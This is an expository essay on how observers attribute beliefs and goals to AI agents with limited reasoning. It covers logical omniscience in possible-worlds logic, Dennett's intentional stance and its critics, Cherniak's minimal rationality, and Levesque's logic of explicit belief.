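# Attributing beliefs and goals to AI agents with limited reasoning

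## Why standard models of belief describe only perfect reasoners

In philosophy and AI research, attribution means saying that a system has a certain belief, goal or intention. Suppose a user asks a program for a train that reaches Leeds before noon. An observer, who may be a person or another AI agent, might say that the program believes the 9:15 is full, that its goal is to get the user to Leeds before noon, and that it intends to book the 8:40. The belief is how the program takes the world to be, the goal is the outcome it is trying to bring about, and the intention is the course of action it has settled on.

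People attribute beliefs and goals to AI agents mostly because doing so helps them predict what the agents will do. Someone who knows that the program believes the 9:15 train is full, and knows its goal, can expect, without reading its code, that it will look at earlier trains. The prediction depends on the goal as much as the belief. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) gives the example of a woman who believes it is raining. She will take an umbrella, but only if she would rather not get wet. The same reasoning can explain an action afterwards (she took the umbrella because she thought it was raining), and it also applies to agents without language. Frank Ramsey, whom Parikh quotes, was willing to say that a chicken believes a caterpillar to be poisonous, meaning only that the chicken avoids such caterpillars after unpleasant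 experiences with them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Another reason to attribute beliefs to AI agents is that nobody can define lying or deception without them. On the usual definition, an agent lies when it asserts something it believes is false in order to make someone else believe it. If the booking program tells its user that the 9:15 train has seats when the train is full, the program has lied only if it believed the train was full, and otherwise it was just wrong.

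The standard accounts of what an agent believes and how it chooses describe an agent with no limits. It has drawn every conclusion that its beliefs support, and it picks the best of all the options open to it. Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, attacked the account of choice in 1955 and 1956. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates his point with the search for an apartment. To find the best one, a tenant would have to list every apartment on the market, score each for cost, size, quiet and distance from work, estimate the chance of getting each, and compare the results, which nobody has the information or time to do. Simon's alternative was "satisficing", which means setting a threshold for what is good enough and taking the first apartment that passes it. On a common reading, he meant this as the standard for judging whether a human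 choice is rational, not as second best, though critics reply that working out where to put the threshold may be as hard as optimising. A boundedly rational agent is one that reasons sensibly but with limited time, memory or computation.

Beliefs run into the same limits. Christopher Cherniak pointed out in 1986 that even checking one's beliefs for consistency is hopeless by brute force. With 140 logically independent beliefs there are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of true and false to go through, about 1.4 × 10⁴², and the encyclopedia puts the time for a very fast supercomputer at 20 billion years. (It describes the figure as a number of pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs.)

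### Belief as truth in every world the agent cannot rule out

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out the standard formal model of belief in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. The model is based on possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be, or at least complete with respect to the matters under discussion. In a 1969 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, Hintikka assumed that attributing an attitude to a person divides the possible worlds into those compatible with the attitude and those incompatible with it.

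The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) builds a small model of this kind around a woman called Zoe, who cannot see whether there is a hen or a dog in the yard. The model has four possible worlds: a hen and a dog, a hen alone, a dog alone, and neither. A hen would cluck constantly, and a dog would never bark. Zoe hears clucking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds have a hen, so she knows there is one, but only one of them has a dog, so she does not know whether there is a dog.

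The general rule for belief has the same shape. Write Bφ for "the agent believes φ", where φ stands for any sentence. Then

Bφ is true at a world w if and only if φ is true at every world that the agent, when in w, cannot rule out.

The model represents false beliefs by letting an agent's beliefs, unlike its knowledge, rule out the actual world. If the clucking came from a recording and the yard was empty, Zoe would have ruled out the actual world and would falsely believe that there was a hen in the yard. In this model, learning something means ruling out more worlds.

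This model is attractive because it handles ignorance, false belief and learning with a single mechanism. It also doesn't require the agent to store beliefs as sentences, so it applies as easily to a dog or a thermostat as to a logician.

### How omniscience follows

Two principles hold in every model built this way. Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, states them for knowledge and remarks that his main arguments apply to belief as well. Logicians know the first as axiom K:

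B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ)

In standard models of belief, an agent that believes φ and "if φ then ψ" also believes ψ. Both beliefs are true in every world the agent cannot rule out, so ψ is true in all of those worlds too, and the agent therefore believes it.

The other principle, the rule of necessitation, is that if φ is a theorem of logic, then so is Bφ. A theorem is true in every world, so it is true in every world the agent cannot rule out.

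Together these yield logical omniscience, the property of believing all logical truths and all logical consequences of one's beliefs. Duc separates three forms of it. Belief in all logical truths is simply necessitation over again. Belief in all consequences takes three lines. Suppose that ψ follows logically from φ, which makes φ → ψ a theorem:

1. B(φ → ψ), by necessitation.
2. B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ), by axiom K.
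3. Bφ → Bψ, from lines 1 and 2.

So an agent that believes φ also believes ψ. If the conclusion needs two premises, the theorem has the form φ₁ → (φ₂ → ψ), and one more use of axiom K shows that an agent that believes both premises believes ψ. If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, each follows from the other, so applying the three lines in each direction shows that the agent believes φ exactly when it believes ψ.

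The problem starts at line 1. Necessitation depends only on whether a proof of φ → ψ exists, so the model treats the agent as believing φ → ψ even if the proof takes a million steps and nobody has found it. Giving up only the most extreme results would not save the model. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, lists seven closure conditions of this sort, some of them quite modest (whoever knows "φ and ψ" knows φ and knows ψ), and Duc holds that even axiom K alone is too strong for a realistic agent.

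In the possible-worlds model, anyone who believes a statement also believes every statement logically equivalent to it. This form of logical omniscience has odd results, even though it looks the most harmless. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) adapts a case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England had views on whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid a war with France" is logically equivalent to "England can avoid a war with France, and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France", since the added clause is a tautology. So if William believed the first statement, then in the model he also believed the second.

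Standard models also fail to describe agents with contradictory beliefs. A contradiction is true in no world, so an agent could believe one only by ruling out every world. It would then believe everything, because the model counts a sentence as believed when it is true in every remaining world, and this holds trivially when none remain. The usual versions of the model avoid this by requiring that at least one world remains, so no agent in the model holds contradictory beliefs. People do hold them, mostly without harm. Parikh observes that someone may believe that all men are equal and also that two particular men, Gandhi and Hitler, are not, and still refuse to agree that pigs fly.

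### The number 8051

Carl Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a problem from a high-school mathematics contest around 1960: factor 8051 in five minutes, without a calculator. He knew he could factor it by trying possible divisors up to its square root, a little under 90, and he was sure he could get through them in time. But he suspected there was a trick and spent a couple of minutes looking for it. He got worried, started dividing too late, and missed the problem. The trick was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

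When the time ran out, the young Pomerance clearly did not believe that 83 divides 8051. According to the possible-worlds model he did, and had done since before he sat down. He could read the number and he knew the rules of arithmetic, which we can call A. That 83 divides 8051 follows from A, so "if A, then 83 divides 8051" is a theorem. By necessitation he believed that theorem, and since he also believed A, he believed by axiom K that 83 divides 8051. We can reach the same conclusion more directly by considering the worlds themselves. In every world where the rules of arithmetic hold, 83 × 97 equals 8051, so there was never a world for him to rule out. Since learning in this model means ruling out worlds, and a successful calculation rules out none, finding the factors would have changed nothing in the model.

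An observer who trusted the model would have predicted that he would write down 83 × 97 at once. He could have found the answer with only twenty-three divisions by trying the primes in order, since 83 is the twenty-third prime. The model's predictions are much worse for larger numbers. Some codes, including RSA, are secure only as long as nobody can factor a certain large public number. In the model, every eavesdropper believes the correct factors as soon as they see the number, so these codes protect nothing. In reality, a 129-digit RSA challenge number was not factored until 1994, and one published estimate had put the time needed at 40 quadrillion years.

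Leaving hard truths out of the model would not solve the problem, because anyone who has the two factors can check that "83 × 97 = 8051" in seconds. Parikh makes the point more generally: computational complexity, the theory of how much work a problem takes, makes sense for an infinite family of questions, and appealing to it over a single question misses the issue. How Pomerance had spent his five minutes kept him from believing that 83 divides 8051, and the model has no way to represent this.

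### Implicit belief, and what prediction needs

Hintikka saw the problem in 1962 but kept the model, arguing that it describes what an agent cannot reasonably disown. If a man says he does not know whether q, but q follows from things he says he knows, then somebody can show him an argument for q that he would accept, and it would then be irrational of him to keep saying he does not know. On this reading, "believes" means something like "is committed to".

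Jago shows that the defence fails whichever test of commitment it uses. If the test is whether the agent would accept an argument for q, its results differ from the logic's in both directions. An intuitionist, who rejects some of the rules of classical logic, will refuse arguments that Hintikka's system allows, and some sentences are too long for any physical agent to take in. Conversely, nearly everybody accepts with little or no argument that nothing is red all over and green all over at the same time, which is not a theorem of the system. If the test is instead whether a proof of q exists, it matches the logic perfectly, but saying that "the agent is committed to whatever has a proof" only restates the rule that needed defending.

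The commitment reading is reasonable enough as a norm, since Pomerance ought to have accepted the factors once somebody had shown them to him. But we can't use it to predict what he would write on his answer sheet.

Another defence reinterprets what the model describes. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, argued that Hintikka's kind of model suits the knowledge bases of AI systems badly, and distinguished explicit from implicit belief. An explicit belief is one that the agent actually holds and can act on now. An implicit belief is whatever follows from the agent's explicit beliefs, whether or not the agent has worked it out. If B means implicit belief, the omniscience is no longer a mistake, because that 83 divides 8051 did follow from what Pomerance knew. Jago grants that the idealisation is harmless in some applications, and an engineer who asks what a machine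 in a network could work out from the messages it has received is asking only about implicit knowledge.

Duc accepts this reading but replies that it doesn't accomplish the main task, which is to predict or explain what an agent does. For that, an observer needs to know what the agent actually knows, not what it could know in principle. This seems right, and it applies to lying too. Suppose a language model makes an honest mistake and tells its user that 8051 is prime. If its beliefs include everything that follows from the rules of arithmetic, it has asserted something it believes to be false, which is half of the definition of a lie. If lying is defined using implicit belief, every arithmetic error meets that half of the definition.

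Some philosophers defend the perfect reasoner as a simple starting point, like the frictionless plane in physics. The comparison is fair only if someone later relaxes the idealization. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that physicists do this and get more accurate models, whereas many philosophers treat their results about ideal agents as final. Relaxing the idealization is also harder than it sounds. If a logician just deletes axiom K and necessitation, the agent is no longer omniscient, but an observer who knows some of its beliefs can infer nothing about the rest. Duc calls this the dilemma between logical omniscience and logical ignorance. Logics designed to avoid this dilemma either restrict what an agent believes at one moment or count the steps it takes to reach a conclusion.

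### Three ways of falling short

Pomerance had not drawn the conclusion that 83 divides 8051. Another contestant might have drawn a wrong conclusion, such as that 8051 is prime. A third might have found 83 but acted badly on it, by copying it down as 38. All three fail the problem, but an observer has to distinguish these failures to predict what each contestant will do next.

Parikh defines two failures of belief in terms of the sentences an agent will say yes or no to. An agent's beliefs are incomplete when it says yes to the premises but does not say yes to something that follows from them. They are incoherent when it says no to something that follows. A well-known puzzle often produces incoherence. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.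 Parikh cites Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, which reports that 47 of 93 students at Princeton and 164 of 293 at the University of Michigan got it wrong. Any of them could have refuted the tempting answer with one addition.

An agent that has reached no conclusion may keep looking, ask for help or refuse a bet, whereas one that has reached a wrong conclusion stops looking and takes the bet. In Plato's *Meno*, which Parikh uses as his running example, Socrates asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square must be to give it twice the area of a square with side two. The boy answers four, confidently, and then three. He admits that he doesn't know only after Socrates has shown him that both answers are wrong. Socrates counts this as progress. The boy can now be taught, and he soon agrees that the side they want is the diagonal of the smaller square.

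The possible-worlds model can represent someone as undecided or wrong, as long as the cause is a lack of information. Zoe is undecided about the dog because it is present in one of her remaining worlds and absent from the other. Kubyshkina and Petrolo describe a woman who wrongly believes that her brother is in Rome, because he is there in all the worlds she considers possible. The model cannot represent someone as undecided or wrong about whether 83 divides 8051. Being undecided would require at least one world in which 83 does not divide 8051, and being wrong would require considering only such worlds possible, but 83 divides 8051 in every world. Zoe could settle her question by looking into the yard, whereas Pomerance had all the information he needed but had not thought enough, which the model cannot represent.

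An agent can also reach the right conclusion and then act badly on it. Its beliefs may have no flaws, but they are harder for an observer to infer from its actions. Parikh imagines a woman who prefers to stay dry, says that it is raining, and goes out without her umbrella. She may be irrational, she may be deceiving somebody, or she may not know what the words mean, and he thinks the only way to decide is to weigh the evidence. An observer who assumes that she always acts for the best must conclude that she believes the sky is clear or that she likes getting wet.

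## The intentional stance and how much rationality it assumes

An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance starts by assuming that the agent will choose the best action. Dennett's usual example was a chess-playing computer, whose next move an opponent can predict in three ways. An opponent who takes the physical stance works out the move from the state of the hardware and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. One who takes the design stance works it out from the program, assuming that nothing breaks. One who takes the intentional stance ignores the hardware and the program and asks what a good move would be, given the information the computer has about the game.

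Dennett set out the procedure in a passage that Jago (2006), in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, quotes before attacking it. (Jago's paper is an unpublished draft, though he deposited it in a public archive.) It has four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
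4. Predict that it will do whatever a rational agent with those beliefs would do to further those goals.

Dennett's rule for the second step is to credit the system with every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light has just come on. The observer supposes that the robot believes its battery is low, believes the docking station is in the kitchen, and wants to recharge. A rational agent with those beliefs and that desire would head for the kitchen, so the observer expects the robot to go there. To explain why the robot has turned towards the kitchen, the observer instead starts from the behaviour, supposes that it was rational, and looks for beliefs and desires that would make it so. The assumption of rationality therefore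 helps the observer choose which beliefs to attribute and connects those beliefs to behaviour.

An observer can take the intentional stance without holding a view about what goes on inside the system. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique that first appeared in 1981, retells Dennett's story of two robots built to act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's. Sally's program produces the same actions by a different method, and her delays and errors may not match Mary's. Dennett held that Mary's beliefs and desires predict the behaviour of all three equally well, so an observer may attribute them to all three. This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Researchers have since developed mathematical versions of this idea.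 Dennett mentions Sally's errors only in passing, but an observer who wants to predict when an agent will go wrong needs the information that distinguishes Sally from Mary.

Donald Davidson reached a similar requirement by asking how we interpret other people's words and actions. Under his principle of charity, an interpreter should look for an interpretation on which the speaker is mostly right and consistent. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, quotes him as requiring "a large degree of rationality and consistency" of anyone to whom we attribute beliefs. Davidson also doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c and c to a at the same time. Cherniak thinks Davidson has moved here from requiring a large degree of consistency to requiring perfect consistency, and that people's preferences are quite often circular.

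### Versions made for computers

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) asked when a person may say that a machine knows she wants a reservation to Boston and could give her one, but won't. He considered such an attribution legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat easily passes the test of legitimacy, even though those beliefs hardly go beyond "too hot", "too cold" and "all right". But nobody needs them to understand a thermostat, because its workings are so simple. McCarthy thought attribution was most useful for systems whose structure we know very incompletely.

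He also argued that it can be useful when the observer has the complete program listing. In principle such an observer could simulate the program and never mention beliefs. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* gives six reasons for mentioning them anyway:

- The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, and what the observer does find out may be easiest to express as beliefs and goals.
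- A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or the observer may not know enough about the surroundings to set one up.
- Attributed beliefs may support general statements about the program that no finite number of simulations would establish.
- They may be easier to follow than the listing.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so a programmer can often diagnose a fault as a false belief first and look for the faulty code afterwards.
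- The difference between two programs may be easiest to describe as a difference in what they believe.

All six concern the limits of the observer, who may also be a program. McCarthy's example is a program that plans trips and has to attribute knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers. He preferred to attribute mental qualities one at a time, because the machines of his day had what *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* calls "rather varied little minds". This approach seems to assume less than Dennett's first step, which is to treat the whole system as rational before attributing anything to it.

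Newell's *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, started from the levels at which engineers already describe computers. Electronic devices make up circuits, circuits make up logic elements, and programs run on top of those. Each level has its own components and laws of behaviour. A programmer can work without knowing circuit design, even though the program reduces to what the circuits do. Newell proposed a further level above the program, at which we describe a system only by its goals, available actions and knowledge. The law of behaviour at this level is a principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action.

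Newell took these levels to be real features of the system, whereas Dennett at his most sceptical called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" that help us calculate. The difference matters little to an observer who only wants a prediction, because the principle makes no allowance for how long an agent takes to work out what its knowledge implies. If knowing the rules of arithmetic counts as knowing everything that follows from them, the principle implies that Pomerance would write down the product of 83 and 97 at once. McCarthy also pointed out that attributed beliefs differ from the lower levels. We can work out what a program will output without considering the individual switching elements. But when we attribute mental states to people, he wrote, the description is always highly incomplete, and nobody can fully predict behaviour at that level from laws at the same level.

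### Wrong change

If an observer assumes that an agent believes every relevant truth its experience has made available, the observer will struggle to explain how the agent could believe anything false. Dennett replied that the falsehood "has to start somewhere", for instance in a misperception or a lie. Once the observer finds the source, the rest of the agent's behaviour makes sense again.

Stich brought up mistakes that have no such source. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change, Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we first adjust the beliefs and goals we attribute, and question the agent's rationality only afterwards. On that policy, Stich should first wonder whether the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. In another of Stich's cases, an astronaut sends his craft into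 a spin. Perhaps the computer was down and he slipped while calculating the setting by hand, or he could see an asteroid through the window and forgot to allow for its gravity. These are ordinary explanations in terms of what the astronaut believed, but an observer who treats him as a perfect reasoner can't give them, because a perfect reasoner neither slips nor forgets.

Dennett's answer, as Jago reports it, is that if the boy gave the wrong change because of a momentary malfunction, no belief or desire made it the sensible thing to do, and it is a mistake to search for one. This seems right about a plain slip, which the boy couldn't explain either. The drawback, which Dennett accepted, is that predicting lapses is in principle beyond the scope of intentional explanation. He granted that people make such predictions all the time (once you move your queen, he'll forget about your knight),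 but he regarded them as loose generalisations that would become design-stance predictions if anyone made them rigorous. Stich replied that psychologists who study errors of reasoning describe them almost entirely in terms of what people believe and infer, and argued that their hypotheses would make no sense on Dennett's view.

Dennett also suggested that evolution makes creatures nearly as rational as the stance assumes, since natural selection should favour those with true beliefs and sound ways of forming them. Stich answers that selection favours useful beliefs, even false ones. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every food resembling the one it ate will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but it will do very well where food is plentiful.

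### A chess player short of time

Jago accepts Dennett's answer for plain slips but offers a case that it doesn't cover. A chess player could win by a particular series of moves, but he has limited time and can look only a certain number of moves ahead, so he doesn't find the series and loses. The winning moves follow from the rules, which he knows, and the board, which he can see. An observer following Dennett's steps would therefore predict that he plays the winning moves in this game and in every other.

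The player who missed the winning line did not malfunction. He had reasons for his moves, and if shown the line afterwards, he might say that he could have found it with more time. If we used the intentional stance in the same way for an exam, we would expect any first-year student who knows the rules of logic and wants to answer truthfully to do very well. Jago concludes that an observer should never attribute a belief that the agent, given its cognitive limits, could not assent to.

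Dennett could treat the lost game like the wrong change and explain it from the design stance. I doubt that the intentional stance would then apply to much, because no human player can calculate a normal game through to its end, and chess was his own favourite example. An opponent who predicts good moves must be using a limited idea of what a good move is. Cherniak made the same point about idealised theories in general. He wrote that theorists tend to miss how far people fall short of the ideal because the theorists can't identify the ideal action either. In effect, they are predicting with a theory of which inferences people can manage.

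Jago also separates a player who overlooks a distant consequence from one who blunders because he thinks his opponent's queen can move only one square at a time. We can blame the second player for his mistake, but the first may be blameless, especially if a chess computer needs several hours to find what he missed. We should also predict different things of them, since extra time would help the first player, while the second will keep misjudging queens until somebody corrects him.

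### Revising downwards from perfection

Dennett had a general method for agents that fall short of perfect rationality, which Jago calls downwards revision. The observer first assumes a perfectly rational agent, which believes everything its beliefs imply and holds no contradictory beliefs, and then removes beliefs as circumstances require. The agent only has to be rational enough to reach the implications that matter to its current situation. Elsewhere, however, Datteri notes that Dennett denied that rationality means either logical consistency or believing every consequence of one's beliefs, and openly declined to say what it does mean.

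Jago asks what scale the observer is supposed to move down, and how. Dennett had worried about this too, and wrote that fixing a permissible level of error would be like adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it has no more than k illegal moves.

One method Jago considers uses a justification network, a record of which beliefs support which others. Beliefs that come straight from experience need no support. Every other belief gets a complexity score, the length of the shortest path back to a set of beliefs that supports it. The observer then removes the beliefs with the highest scores first. In Pomerance's case, "8051 is odd" would survive a cut that removed "83 divides 8051".

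His first objection is that competence varies from subject to subject. A mathematician who has worked on a theorem for months holds beliefs about it that depend on very long chains of reasoning. Her reasoning may be much less extensive in other fields, even other mathematical ones. If the limit on the length of reasoning is high enough to include her beliefs about the theorem, it also includes countless other conclusions that she has never considered. A lower limit would exclude her beliefs about the theorem.

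Jago's second objection is that the same beliefs can have several justifications. Suppose an agent believes φ, ψ and "if φ then ψ". It may have started with φ and the conditional and inferred ψ, or started with φ and ψ and inferred the conditional, which in classical logic follows from ψ alone. An observer who begins with all three beliefs can't tell which one the agent inferred, and so can't tell how much reasoning the attribution credits to the agent or how much to take away. Jago recommends working upwards from a small set of starting beliefs instead.

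I don't think either objection shows that downwards revision is impossible. The first is an objection to using one cut for every subject, and it applies whichever direction the observer works in. Jago admits that his own model, which works upwards and counts steps of reasoning, also treats an agent as equally competent on every subject, and he corrects this by ignoring lines of reasoning that stray from the topic. An observer working downwards could do the same or set a different cut for each subject. The second objection is harder to meet, but Jago meets it by using extra information. He determines the agent's starting beliefs from a list of what it has observed, and with the same list an observer working downwards would know which belief the agent had inferred.

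Jago's arguments suggest that an observer doesn't need to start by assuming perfect rationality and then revise downwards. Revising downwards requires knowing the agent's starting beliefs and how hard each further conclusion is to reach, and anyone who knows both can attribute beliefs directly. Jago still uses perfect rationality to describe what an agent is committed to, which sets an upper limit on what it can believe.

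### Measuring others against ourselves

Everything described so far is normative attribution, in which the observer attributes the beliefs the agent ought to have. Dennett distinguishes this from projective attribution, in which the observer attributes the beliefs they would have in the agent's place. Projection goes back to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who called attribution "an essentially dramatic act", in which we imagine ourselves into someone's state of mind and report what we would then say.

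Stich developed this into an alternative to Dennett's account. On his account, when we say that someone believes it is raining, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to sincerely say "it's raining." The similarity depends partly on the inferences she would draw. If they are too unlike ours, we become reluctant to say she has that belief.

This account explains why only some mistakes puzzle us. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who failed to halt an operation before an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a sign of danger, but deriving it required a theorem that was proved only six months after the accident. Nobody finds Oscar's failure mysterious. Otto, a junior employee, had to order an evacuation if a red light flashed. He can't excuse himself by saying that he had memorised the instruction,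 was paying attention and saw the light, but that evacuating never occurred to him. We can't imagine failing in that way, so we look for a hidden motive.

Projection also spares the observer from deciding what an agent ought to believe, a question Stich thinks often has no clear meaning. When a fly passes, for example, it is unclear whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right, only that there is food there, or only that something tasty will follow if it flicks its tongue.

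Projection works only as well as the observer resembles the agent. Jago describes an expert who has taught a novice the rules of chess and then sees her make a bad move. The novice presumably made it because she believed it was her best. But she ought not to have believed that, given what she knew, and the expert wouldn't have believed it in her place, so neither method gives the right answer. If the observer is a perfect reasoner, the two methods always agree, and both are wrong about agents who reason imperfectly.

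An expert who is good at imagining being someone else might pretend to be a weaker player. But to know how much weaker, the expert needs some idea of what novices can and can't foresee, so projection depends on a theory of the novice's abilities. With unfamiliar kinds of agent, the observer may have no basis for pretending. Stich accepted this, and held that beliefs and desires can't be used to explain the behavior of the exotic and the insane. This would be a serious restriction for AI agents that reason very differently from people.

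### Some inferences, but not all

Cherniak's alternative drops both the perfect reasoner and the comparison with oneself. He begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", then watches her run to save the picture. Once we hear the plan, it seems obvious that the trick would work. Cherniak asks what Holmes had to assume about her reasoning.

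If an observer assumed nothing about a woman's rationality and took her to believe whatever statements she would affirm, he could predict what she would say yes to and very little else. Nothing would connect her belief that fire destroys photographs with her running into a burning room to save them. If he instead assumed that she would do everything that, according to her beliefs, would serve her desires, he would have to conclude that she had no beliefs or desires at all. She is sometimes forgetful, and some of those actions depend on inferences that no finite creature could make, even with the resources of the whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe.

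Since we do predict people from their beliefs, and could not do so on either assumption, Cherniak concludes that we must be using something in between, which he calls minimal rationality:

An agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires will attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions.

An action is apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. The same condition applies to inferences. Suppose someone believes that she is standing below a dam, that the dam will break if it rains, and that it is raining. If she drew no useful conclusions from beliefs like these, she would have no reason to run, and we would have no grounds for attributing those beliefs to her. Cherniak adds that the agent must not attempt too many inappropriate actions. Otherwise a creature that behaved at random would eventually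 qualify as having any beliefs we chose to attribute to it.

Cherniak thinks that in many situations the perfect reasoner is more like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once wrongly believed burning things released, than like the idealisations of physics to which its defenders compare it. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Many people have wanted all their lives to know whether it follows from the axioms of number theory. A perfect reasoner would know, and would find most of mathematics trivial, yet we don't deny that these people accept the axioms. Aiming at the ideal would even be irrational, because an agent that tried to check every consequence of its beliefs would have no time to do what it needs to survive.

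Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfect rationality. Cherniak's answer is the psychology of the particular agent, which includes a theory of feasible inferences (which ones the agent finds easy or hard) and a theory of memory. Someone who has in mind both that trumpet practice angers her landlord and that she is practising now will almost certainly draw the conclusion. If she holds both beliefs but has never put them together, she may well not. The theory of memory also explains how people can live with contradictions, because the conflicting beliefs come to mind in different situations. Stich's astronaut can likewise be described as knowing about the asteroid but not using that knowledge in his calculation.

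"Some, but not necessarily all" is vague. Cherniak defends the vagueness by pointing out that you can warn someone not to sit on an antique chair without measuring how fragile it is. This defence works for the question of whether a system has beliefs at all, but predicting what the system will do next depends almost entirely on the theory of which inferences are difficult. Cherniak could rely on the theory that people already have about each other, but nobody has one ready for a new artificial agent. Jago suggests using the inference rules that the system follows, which works well for a program written as a list of rules but offers little help with a neural network, whose rules nobody wrote down.

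### Does the observer need to assume rationality at all?

Researchers in robotics have tried to measure whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. The most developed test shows participants 34 short scenes, each in three photographs, of a humanoid robot called iCub. In one scene, iCub leans towards its opponent's cards while the opponent is looking away. The participant moves a slider between two descriptions, one saying that iCub was trying to cheat and the other that it was briefly unbalanced. The researchers average the slider positions from all the scenes into a score from 0 to 100. Datteri argues that this covers only half of the stance. A participant may think that the robot wants to cheat, but the score doesn't show whether she expects it to go about cheating sensibly.

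He holds that attributing mental states and attributing rationality are independent. An observer can attribute rationality to a system without attributing mental states to it, by working out which behaviour would best serve the system's goal, given its surroundings and computing limits. The psychologist John Anderson studied human memory this way, and the method works just as well for a thermostat, which has a goal but no desires.

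An observer can attribute beliefs and desires to a robot without assuming it is rational by using particular rules to connect those states to behaviour. One of Datteri's rules is that if a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and believes the docking station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. This behaviour is sensible, but an observer can use the rule without considering whether it is. Another rule might be that the robot makes a complete turn and stops. The rules can even describe bad logic. For example, a robot might always conclude that today is Friday when told that it is laundry day and that if today is Friday, it is laundry day. An observer who knew this could predict the mistake, which Dennett thought intentional explanation could not do. Datteri suggests calling this approach a "mentalistic design stance". He leaves open whether ordinary people take it towards robots,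 and he takes no side on whether everyday talk about human minds assumes rationality.

A pedestrian may be sure that a self-driving car wants to avoid hurting her and still hesitate to cross because she isn't sure it will act on that desire. As a model for testing what people expect, Datteri points to an experiment by György Gergely and colleagues (1995) with one-year-old infants. One group watched a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to reach its goal. Another watched it take the same path with nothing in the way. Both groups then saw the ball move across an open field. Infants who had seen it avoid an obstacle were more surprised when it took the familiar curve than when it went straight, apparently because they expected it to take the shortest route available. Datteri thinks a similar test might work for robots, though it would rest on a very narrow definition of rationality.

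His argument seems convincing for one rule at a time, but it can't extend to all of them at once. He allows that an observer might assume that a robot always does the least rational thing, given its beliefs and desires. But a vacuum cleaner that wanted to recharge and always did whatever was worst for that goal would behave just like one that wanted to run flat and pursued that goal well, so its behaviour would give the observer no reason to prefer the first description. As Cherniak required, some of what an agent does has to make sense given its beliefs and desires, or there is no basis for attributing them to it.

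## Logics that limit what an agent believes at one moment

Cherniak required an agent to draw some, but not necessarily all, of the useful inferences open to it, and left psychologists to work out which ones. Logicians and AI researchers have tried to build this limit into the formal model of belief. Most kept Hintikka's rule that an agent believes whatever is true in every world it cannot rule out, and either changed what counts as a world or added a further condition. The best-known proposals are all static: they describe an agent's beliefs at a single moment and leave out the reasoning that produced them.

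### Levesque's situations

Levesque developed a logic of explicit belief by replacing possible worlds with situations. According to Wooldridge's *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, he took this idea from situation semantics, a theory of meaning. In a possible world, every sentence is either true or false, but in a situation, a sentence can also be both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every situation that the agent cannot rule out.

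Suppose the booking program explicitly believes that the 9:15 is full, and that if the 9:15 is full, the user should take the 8:40. In Levesque's logic, "if p then q" means "not p, or q". Consider a situation where "the 9:15 is full" is both true and false, and "the user should take the 8:40" is not true. Both premises are true in this situation, the second because "the 9:15 is not full" is true, but the conclusion is not. A program that can't rule out this situation may therefore believe both premises without believing the conclusion, so axiom K fails. Necessitation also fails, because "the 9:15 is full or it isn't" is not true in a situation where "the 9:15 is full" is neither true nor false. The program can also believe a contradiction without believing everything, because a situation can make one contradiction true without making every other sentence true.

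Duc objects that Levesque's agent still knows every theorem of a relevance logic, a kind of logic that requires a real connection between premises and conclusion. The theorems that matter here state that one sentence entails another, so the agent believes everything its beliefs entail in this weaker logic, however much work the derivation would take.

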